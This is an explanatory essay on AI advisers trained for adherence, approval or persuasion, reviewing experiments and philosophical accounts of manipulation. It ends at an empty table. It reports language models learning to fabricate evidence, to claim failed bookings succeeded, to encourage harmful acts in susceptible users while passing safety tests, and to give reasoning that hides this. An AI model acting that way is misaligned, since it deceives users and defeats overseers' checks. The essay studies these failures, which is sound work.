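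The benefit of adjusting advice for adherence also depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a patient who moves between stages of illness while a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose. The ideal plan was a low dose in the two mildest stages and a high dose in the rest. If the doctor's usual practice was always to give a low dose, this plan was the best advice only when adherence was at least 82%, and recommending it regardless of adherence could lose up to 6.5% of the achievable benefit. If the usual practice was always to give a high dose, the loss was close to zero.

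An adviser can recommend an easier course without distortion if it is open about doing so. The system can tell the clinician that the intensive treatment cures more patients when someone adjusts the dose, that this often doesn't happen, and that it therefore recommends the single visit. This doesn't mislead her, and she can choose the intensive treatment if she knows that she will see the patient again. But if the screen shows only "recommended treatment: single visit", she may reasonably conclude that nothing works better. A patient who could have had the intensive treatment then has a chance of cure ten percentage points lower because other clinicians often don't adjust the dose.

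Many people seem to dislike giving up advice that works better for advice that more people will follow. Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked Americans which of two pieces of advice an app should show. In one scenario, the app advised a driver hurrying to an airport. In one version, the first route gave a 90% chance of catching the flight but only 15% of users would take it, while the second gave a 15% chance and 90% would take it. In another version, the figures were 60% and 45%. Of the 817 people in the analysis, 80.5% preferred to show the advice that worked best when followed. The share ranged from about 74% for training for a race or living more healthily to 90% for the route. People answered much the same whether they imagined themselves as the app's developer or its user.

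This doesn't show that people would accept worse results overall to get the best advice. Dove and colleagues used mirrored figures, so about the same number of drivers would catch their flight with either route, about 14 in 100 in the first version and between 27 and 28 in the second. Participants may have used the individual's chance of success to break the tie. The researchers also excluded about half the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding.

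An experiment on hiring shows that designers can tailor advice to its recipients without hiding anything from them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had 1,083 people each make hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, so participants needed no help with those, but sales and communications applicants were harder to judge.

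One version of the algorithm recommended hiring an applicant whenever at least half of all applicants with the same personality type were good, which was the most accurate rule it could follow alone. A second version ignored the engineers and gave the best recommendation for the other two jobs. It advised against hiring applicants with one personality type, even though at least half of them were good. People made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the first version and 81.6% with the second.

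Participants could see the rule behind their recommendations and knew that the algorithm had no information about the job. They overrode the tailored advice 25.6% of the time and the accurate advice 19.7% of the time, but still made better decisions with the tailored advice. Rewarding an adviser for adherence would therefore have favored the accurate advice, which led to worse decisions. But McLaughlin and Spiess designed the task so that both the participants and the algorithm had exact information about how job, personality and ability were related, which is rare in real hiring.

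Other kinds of compensation work only if the recipient doesn't know about them. Suppose an official expects a programme to reach 40 families, an AI system's honest forecast is 60, and she always settles halfway between her own guess and the advice. The system has to say 80 to bring her to 60. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, give the general formula:

advice = target + (target − her prior guess) ÷ *r*,

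where *r* is the weight she gives the advice relative to her own guess. Here *r* is 1, so the advice is 60 + 20. With an *r* of 0.5 the system would have to say 100. If she learns what it is doing, she will treat 80 as 60 and end up at 50, where honest advice would have left her.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a related form of compensation on 69 people, who took part through a university course and made forecasts as imaginary city managers. Participants saw advice labelled as coming from the city's AI and from a personal AI assistant. In some rounds, without telling participants, the researchers set the city's figure as far from the right answer as the assistant's but on the other side, so that the average of the two was right. Final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average in these rounds and by 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval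 runs from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse.

The adjustment would have removed all error if people had averaged the two pieces of advice. But in earlier rounds with both sources, people gave about a third of the weight in their final forecasts to their own first guess, and somewhat more weight to the city's AI than to the assistant. The researchers also needed to know the right answer to calculate the misleading figure. A real adviser would have only an estimate, and the error in that estimate would add to any mistake about how people respond.

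### When the reward is acceptance

In cheap talk, the adviser can say anything, so a wary listener discounts most of it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion (2011) shows how an adviser can do better without saying anything false. The theory assumes the adviser commits in advance to a way of gathering evidence and then reports the result truthfully, whatever it is.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, so she acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty,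 which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and exactly how the investigation works.

The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She gets 70 cases right, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she would have got the same number right by acquitting everyone. A perfect investigation would have let her get all 100 right.

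An alert system rewarded when clinicians accept its alerts could do the same by selecting which cases trigger a red alert. It would warn the clinician in every case where she should change the prescription, and add as many unnecessary warnings as it could while keeping red alerts just worth following. Each alert could include the true statement that half of all such alerts are correct. She would follow more alerts than if the system warned her only when necessary, and her patients would be worse off.

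But the prosecutor is rewarded for convictions. If he were rewarded for correct verdicts, he would choose the perfect investigation. Bayesian persuasion therefore shows the risk of rewarding an adviser for getting its advice accepted, or for achieving goals the recipient doesn't share. A system rewarded for the tax a city collects is in the prosecutor's position when it advises a councillor who also cares about poor families, and it can choose which true facts he sees.

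### Testing inflated confidence on people

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether distorting advice to compensate for how people use it improves their answers, even when everyone wants the right one. They used four tasks: naming the period of a painting, recognising an American city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and guessing someone's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants placed a marker on a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice as a second marker, and could then move their own. They earned more for being confidently right and less for being confidently wrong.

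The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. The "AI" advice was actually the average of earlier participants' answers, and it was roughly calibrated and less confident on harder questions.

They first collected 49 to 79 people's responses to honest advice on each task. People changed their answers at least slightly about half the time. They then used these data to train two small neural networks. One predicted whether a person would respond to a piece of advice at all, and the other predicted how far she would move her answer. The inputs included her confidence, the confidence level of the advice, whether the advice matched her answer, and details such as her age and education.

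Next they searched for the confidence display that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. The display replaced *A*, the log-odds of the advised answer, with *αA* + *β*. The *α* scales the log-odds and the *β* adds a fixed amount, but neither can change which answer the AI recommends. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, for example, a true confidence of 55% appears as 77%, and 90% appears as 96%. The search settled on a large *β*, so the AI looked fairly sure even when it was guessing. The program arrived at this exaggeration by optimising the accuracy and confidence of the simulated people's final answers, without being instructed to exaggerate.

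Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them honest or inflated confidence. Inflation improved accuracy on nearly all tasks, with larger gains for paintings and cities than for sarcasm and income. The researchers repeated the first two tasks with 50 people each in the UK, using the display they had fitted to Americans. The table gives people's accuracy in the first round of data collection and the extra gain from inflation in the UK.

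| Task | People alone | People with honest advice | Advice alone | Extra gain from inflation, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | Not tested |

The gain across both British tasks was 5.2 points, and the improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from the two countries. The groups were small, so the difference between 8.5 and 1.7 points may be partly due to chance.

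Inflation pushes people towards the advice whether it is right or wrong, so the gains were larger where the advice was more accurate. By the coin-toss arithmetic, if people followed the advice ten percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 2.6 points for paintings, where the advice was 26 points more accurate than the people, but by only about half a point for sarcasm. In the researchers' simulations, the gain from inflation rose from 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate to 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

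Another test on paintings suggests that people benefited more from being pushed to follow the AI's advice than from any better sense of when to trust it. The researchers randomly assigned 100 more Americans to one of four displays. With honest confidence, accuracy rose from 69.0% before the advice to 79.2% after it. With inflated confidence, it rose from 69.9% to 82.7%. It rose from 70.3% to 81.5% with a display that showed the same very high confidence on every question and so did not indicate which advice was shaky. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so these differences are uncertain.

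Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that, because they modified the confidence shown in their experiments, "the AI can mislead the user". They say that their method isn't suitable for practical use, but they also suggest seeing it as a nudge. Whether that description fits depends on where persuasion becomes manipulation. People who see a confident wrong answer don't get the warning that an honest report of uncertainty would have given them. The model of human behaviour predicted that people were most likely to revise their answers when the advice was confidently wrong, since most of them had initially been right.

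The participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, and the advice was usually more accurate than their own judgment. The researchers did not test experts, such as doctors, who may have good reasons to resist advice. They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so nobody could find out that the AI was less accurate than its displayed confidence suggested. Someone who used such a system every day might notice that answers shown with 77% confidence were right little more than half the time. She would then start to discount the displayed confidence, even when the system's actual confidence was high. A developer who retrained the system on her new behaviour would then have a reason to inflate the figures further.

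## What language models learn when rewarded for changing minds

Vodrahalli and colleagues' program could distort only the confidence score shown next to an answer. A language model writes the whole message, so training can change the facts it presents as well as how sure it sounds.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses and a program gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

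In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used this method to train small language models to persuade. They rewarded belief shift, the change in the listener's stated probability after hearing the model. The models became much more persuasive, and much of what they learned was to make things up.

### The prosecutor and the juror

The researchers built a game from criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. In each of 1,221 cases, one model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of the evidence. Another model plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor argues for a conviction over three rounds, and after each round the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

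The prosecutors were two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the prosecutor's claims were true, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

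Some jurors were neutral and started at 50%. Others were stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to change their minds reluctantly and only for overwhelming, corroborated evidence.

The researchers trained the prosecutors for 100 steps, then tested them on 100 cases they had held back. The stubborn juror's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the 8-billion-parameter model. A juror who starts out 10% sure of guilt and shifts by 0.86 ends up 96% sure.

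Wei and colleagues had another language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they class as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence. Others coerce the juror, for example by telling it what probability to believe. The number of misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, but fabrication grew much faster. Against the stubborn juror, the prosecutors went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 73% of games contained false information after training against a neutral juror, and nearly 100% did after training against a stubborn one.

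The same model played the juror and did the checking. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but they saw each verdict before making their own judgment, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed in a back room. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession by one of the defendants and footage from a pub's surveillance camera, neither of which was in the evidence. The trial took place long before surveillance cameras existed.

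### Why resistance led to more fabrication

This case suggests why the prosecutor fabricated more when facing the stubborn juror. Every case file contains limited evidence, which a neutral juror may find sufficient. The stubborn juror wanted a kind of proof that was not in the file, so the prosecutor could supply it only by inventing it. The prosecutor could also earn more reward by persuading the stubborn juror, since a juror who starts at 10% can move by up to 90 points and one who starts at 50% by only 50.

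The juror also could not be expected to catch a lie, because it had been told that the prosecutor might hide some evidence but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true". A human juror would have asked how the pub came to have a camera. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when its listener is hard to convince but easy to fool. Someone taking advice from an AI can be both. For example, a doctor may be reluctant to change a prescription but have no time to look up the study that the AI cites.

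The fabrication continued even when there was little left to gain. In a forgery case, the juror was already 92% sure after two rounds, but the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor went on to invent a document examiner, bank records and a confession under oath.

Honest argument could also earn reward. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which strategies went with a higher final belief from the juror, after adjusting for the strength of the case, the model and the prompt. Fabrication, misrepresentation and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but so were logical appeals and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point). These are correlations, so they don't prove that any one strategy moved the juror. But they suggest that the prosecutors fabricated evidence because the reward didn't distinguish honest from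 dishonest success, rather than because honest argument never worked.

The prosecutor models were trained only on trials, but they also fabricated more in two conversation games from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, using up to five claims that the model is told are true or false. For example, the claim that exercise helps is true, and the claim that cutting out all carbohydrates helps is false. The 8-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many fabricated claims in these games after the trial training. The nutrition game is a narrow test, with only 28 variations built from the same five claims, but it shows that training in one setting can lead a model to fabricate more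 when it gives health advice.

### Lying and failing to notice

A model that states a falsehood may have represented it as false or may have failed to notice that the evidence didn't support it. To tell these cases apart, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked some of these questions outside the game and others in the middle of it, as if a judge had interrupted the prosecutor and required a truthful answer.

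The models recognised some of their fabrications as false and accepted others as true, so both explanations apply. Fabrications from later in training were easier to spot, which fits with their becoming more blatant. But the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at spotting the same fabrications, and all of them did worse when playing the prosecutor than when answering outside the game. Training for persuasion therefore seems to have made the models worse at judging what the evidence supported, as well as encouraging them to go beyond it.

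Questioning a dishonest AI adviser may not expose it, because a model that accepts its own fabrication as true will give the same answer when asked to be honest.

### What reduced the problem

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, all against the stubborn juror. In one, they defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In another, before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 614 games that contained no misaligned strategies, taken either from the model itself or from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In a third, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the checking model found.

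| Remedy | Measured | Change in misaligned strategies, 4B model | Change, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Rules and penalties | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
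| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalties | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows faded once the researchers began rewarding belief shift without a penalty. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used forbidden strategies somewhat less than the others. In some games, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway.

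The penalties had a lasting effect because they changed which strategies increased the reward. Each penalty was 0.3, so a misaligned strategy was worth using only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points. But the penalty applied only once per game to each kind of strategy, so inventing a second witness did not increase it. Coercion fell more than distortion.

The penalties also made the models less persuasive. Without penalties, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. With rules and penalties alone, it rose by 27.3% and 26.0%, from a slightly different starting point. Adding demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%, probably because the demonstrations gave the models effective honest arguments to build on. With rules, penalties and demonstrations combined, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty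 about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Finally, the researchers trained the prosecutors to recognise fabricated evidence while continuing to reward belief shift. The models became almost perfect at recognising it, but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. This makes sense if the reward causes these strategies, since a prosecutor that recognises a false claim still gets more reward for making it.

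Even the prosecutors that used the fewest misaligned strategies may mislead, because leaving out evidence is not one of the 11 strategies classed as misaligned. In the theft case, a witness had testified that she carried the bag into the house's front room herself, and the prosecutor's opening argument did not mention it. Cheng and You (*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, 2025) treated persuasion as a choice of what to reveal, as in Bayesian persuasion, and found that reinforcement learning made even a 3-billion-parameter model significantly more persuasive. The 31 strategies that Wei and colleagues accept also include time pressure and priming, which relies on small cues that people may not notice.

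### Rewarding approval

Companies have more reason to train a chatbot on what its users like than on how far it changes their beliefs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, for getting a thumbs up from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model towards the ones users liked and away from those they disliked.

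In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it asked whether the user really wanted to go. In a therapy setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them.

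It isn't realistic that every therapy user would reward such encouragement, so the researchers also ran a version where only 2% would. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The results were similar when the background did not directly describe these users as gullible.

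This targeting makes the problem hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. A clinic that tested such an adviser on a few dozen confident doctors might find nothing wrong with it.

The remedies were less reliable than the penalties used in the trial game. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking, which the screening model was less likely to flag.

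The researchers also read the reasoning that a trained model wrote before replying to therapy users. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the situation. A developer who checked such reasoning for signs of bad intent could easily find only concern for the user.

### Rewarding the winning message

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models for beating a competitor. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a product, a statement for a political candidate or a social media post about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second training method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

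In the paper, a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% gain means that the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version. The 188.6% increase is easier to interpret alongside the underlying rates, which the table gives for the version that used readers' comments.

| Problem in the messages | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
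|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most rose only a little. Each test set had 1,024 items. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The one rate that fell was Llama's disinformation on social media, even though its posts became more popular with the simulated readers.

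El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training with simulated readers had therefore made the pitches more appealing to humans too. The test did not examine whether the pitches people preferred were the misleading ones.

### Weak and null results

In some experiments, rewarding success did not make models less honest. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the house-selling game. They measured "belief misalignment", which is how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before. Across their four tasks, this measure matched people's ratings of deception better than counting false statements did.

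| Model in the house-selling game | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard version trained to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Rewarded for task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for task success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Rewarding task success alone left misalignment about where it started. However, the model's success at the task fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Since the model didn't learn to sell, this result is little evidence about whether learning to sell encourages lying.

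The paper's claim of a 77.6% reduction in deception comes from comparing the last row with the standard version. The model in that row also earned a lower task reward than the standard version's 0.53, but honesty may not be the cause, because the model rewarded only for success scored just as low. The deception measure can also fall when a seller corrects a buyer's mistakes, so the reduction doesn't mean the model told 77.6% fewer lies.

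*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a more informative null result. It tests customer-service agents that have a business reason to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, a neutral question confirms that the model knows what the customer is owed, so ignorance can't explain a later denial. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations that ended the way the company preferred. The model lied in 51% of cases before this training and in 50% to 53% afterwards, depending on the training method. Each estimate is uncertain by eight to ten points in either direction. Training one version on outcomes that customers were owed reduced its lying rate to 40%.

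The contrast with the prosecutors may come from what was rewarded. The customer-service agent took the final action itself, so it could withhold a refund without convincing anyone. The simulated customers could also look up the company's policy, and they caught 68% of the untrained model's lies. The prosecutor was rewarded only if the juror believed it, and the juror could not check its claims. The customer-service agent's training was also limited. Only 10% of the original model's conversations ended in the company's favour, which left few examples to learn from, and the one reinforcement-learning run lasted just 50 steps.

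Optimising a model for belief change doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read political arguments. Training a model on examples of persuasive writing made its arguments more effective, but further training on which arguments had changed earlier readers' views most added no significant gain. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second.

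The evidence suggests that a model can learn to deceive when deception raises its reward, the model happens upon it during training, and the listener can't easily check the model's claims. If any of these conditions is missing, the effect may be small or absent.

### From these experiments to real advisers

Nearly all the listeners in these experiments were language models. The trends in Wei and colleagues' trial game were similar when they replaced the juror with a model from another company, DeepSeek, so the prosecutors were not simply exploiting a quirk of one juror. But unlike real people, the simulated jurors could not later discover that a confession was fake and refuse to listen next time, which would make fabrication less effective over a long relationship. Real people may also have weaknesses that simulated listeners lack. The problem also occurs outside simulations. Williams and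 colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

The models in these training experiments were small (3 billion to 27 billion parameters), and larger models may start out more honest. In the customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied when they had only a business incentive, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large model, lied in more than half of cases. But these models received the incentive in a prompt, and the trial game showed that good behaviour under a prompt can disappear during training. A more capable model would probably also invent more believable evidence than the surveillance footage from the old pub.

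The largest difference is in the reward. The prosecutor was rewarded as much for convicting an innocent person as a guilty one, whereas an outcome-optimised adviser is rewarded only when the recipient does well. In the coin-toss example, raising adherence from 50% to 80% made the clinician right 6 points more often. If invented evidence caused that rise, an adviser rewarded for compliance would gain 30 points, and one rewarded for outcomes would gain only 6. If the adviser were right only 60% of the time, against the clinician's 70%, the same invented evidence would lower the outcome score by 3 points.

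A reward for outcomes should discourage lies that support bad advice, but not those that support good advice. If outcomes are noisy, a model might still not learn to exploit a six-point advantage. Or it might learn to, as the prosecutors did with a much larger one.

None of these studies tests this directly. A direct test would train an adviser whose advice is correct and reward it based on the recipient's actual outcome. Vodrahalli and colleagues came close, but their program couldn't invent facts or leave them out. In one setting studied by Williams and colleagues, users acted on the model's advice and then rated the conversation, and the model learned to leave out the risks of harmful choices. But the researchers had made these choices feel good at first, so the reward measured short-term satisfaction rather than the user's welfare.

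A good version of the experiment would train three copies of one model, with the developer rewarding one for accurate advice, one for getting people to follow its advice and one for how those people fare afterward. All three would advise the same people on tasks with known answers, and some of those people would be reluctant to change their minds. The researchers would then count fabricated claims, omitted facts and overstated confidence. They would also give some recipients information that the adviser lacked, like the crackles in the child's chest, to see whether each copy left room for people to reject its advice when they had good reason to.

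If the copy rewarded for outcomes were as honest as the one rewarded for accuracy, the main danger would be rewarding persuasion for its own sake, and developers could avoid it by choosing a better reward. If the outcome-rewarded copy fabricated more, and mostly to reluctant people who were about to make a mistake, the problem would be harder to catch, because its users would be getting better results and a developer who looked only at outcomes would see a successful product.

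## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A prosecutor that invents a confession is plainly deceiving the juror. Most ways of getting people to follow advice are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people might call manipulation, including exaggeration, guilt trips, peer pressure and constant nagging. Some trick people and others pressure them, so it is hard to find one definition that covers them all.

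Suppose the alert system is right that the coughing child doesn't need an antibiotic, and its developer wants the clinician to follow its advice. The system could use any of these methods, though it would use the fifth for a different patient.

- Inflated confidence: the system estimates that the infection is 80% likely to be viral, but the screen shows 97%.
- A selective statistic: the alert says, truthfully, that the antibiotic doubles the risk of a rash. It leaves out that the risk rises from 1% to 2%.
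- A frightening story: the alert describes a real child who nearly died of an allergic reaction to an antibiotic she didn't need.
- A default order: the form opens with "no antibiotic, review in three days" selected, and the clinician can change it with one click.
- An easier regimen, recommended openly: the system recommends a single-visit treatment. It adds that a two-visit treatment cures more patients when clinicians complete it, but that they often don't.
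- A repeated warning: an accurate alert appears when she enters the prescription, and twice more before she can send it.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Deception is one way of doing this, so the inflated figure is manipulative. The selective statistic is also manipulative if the clinician can't easily find the missing numbers.

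Some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. Susser and colleagues don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think, but find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates customers by putting healthier food at eye level. A default order that nobody mentions is more like the food placement. The story, the open recommendation and the repeated warning are in plain view, so they don't count as manipulation.

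Critics reply that manipulation can be obvious. The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at hiding, because once people recognise an influence they can take it into account. But in this example, recognising the influence didn't stop it from working.

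Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If the clinician discovers that 97% means 80%, the influence no longer counts as manipulation, even though the developer has done nothing differently. By this definition, a clinic could end the manipulation by training its staff to spot inflated figures, even if the developer kept inflating them.

### Bypassed reason

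Another common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken strictly, this covers things like subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) and almost nothing an alert could do. The definition is too broad if it includes every influence that isn't rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does. A smoker may learn nothing new from them, but they aren't obviously manipulative. The same could be true of the story about the allergic child.

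Deception does not fit this view well. A clinician who sees a false figure of 97% and removes the prescription may be reasoning well from that number, although *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. People can also bypass their own reasoning without being manipulated, as when a clinician accepts an honest, accurate alert without deliberating. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept what a reliable source tells them in this way.

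### Trickery and mistakes

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and fear if it is out of proportion to the danger. Noggle's account explains well what is wrong with the inflated figure and the selective statistic. A sensible test for the story, on this account, is whether it leaves the clinician more afraid of allergic reactions than the risk justifies.

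Nagging is harder to explain as trickery, because it needn't give anyone a false belief. Noggle later extended the theory to cover mistakes in general, including acting against one's own judgement. Repeating the alert helps the clinician if she missed it the first time and notices it the second, but it manipulates her if she still thinks the child needs the drug and gives in to clear the screen.

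Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must know that the belief they instill is false or the fear excessive. This matters for language models because the models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors accepted some of their own fabrications as true. If manipulation requires knowing that a claim is false, those fabrications aren't manipulation.

Software may also mislead people without any human intending to trick them. Klenk describes software that tests several web page designs and automatically installs whichever sells most. That design may mislead customers, even though the site's owner only wanted more sales.

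### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account addresses such cases. He argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer aims to be effective but doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. He used to call this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers.

On this account, whether a message is manipulative depends on why someone chose it. A doctor might add the story of the allergic child to show clinicians what a severe reaction looks like, which is not manipulation. A developer who adds the same story because it produced more compliance than five other messages in a test is manipulating them.

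When an adviser is optimised for outcomes, training keeps whatever raises the reward. Under Klenk's definition, even a plain and accurate warning would be manipulative if training kept it only because it worked. Klenk accepts that his definition is broad. It counts parents of small children and officials who design nudges as manipulators, and he thinks manipulation in this sense is often permissible. So a developer needs a further test to separate the accurate warning from an invented confession.

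### Judging by where people end up

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both terms by a statement's effect on the person who receives it, without reference to the adviser's mind, because it is so unclear whether AI systems have intentions. He compares that effect with what the person would think under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to consider it. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her further from the belief she would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her further from the choice she would endorse.

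Tarsney designed this test to catch misleading truths, and it does. The selective statistic is deceptive if it leaves the clinician with a worse estimate of the risk than she had before. The test gives a stranger result for inflated confidence. Suppose she starts out thinking that the infection is 40% likely to be viral, and with full information she would say 80%. The screen shows 97%, she partly discounts it, and she ends up at 75%. Her estimate was 40 points from the one she would give with full information and is now only 5 points away, so the false figure has not deceived her about the child, though it has deceived her about how sure the system is.

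The choice is not manipulative either, if she would endorse withholding the antibiotic. Tarsney's definition of manipulation therefore allows a surprising amount of compensation, given that he opposes letting AI systems deceive people for their own good. His separate definition of deception rules out the inflated figure.

An honest warning can also fail the test. If the clinician has heard crackles in the child's chest and the alert persuades her not to write a prescription she would endorse on reflection, it has led her to a worse decision, even though the AI had no reason to doubt anything in the alert. An AI that tends to do this is manipulative by Tarsney's definition, but most people would call it mistaken.

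### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the six cases, assuming that the clinician would agree with the advice if she had all the information and plenty of time.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassed reason | Trickery or mistake | Indifference | Tarsney's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
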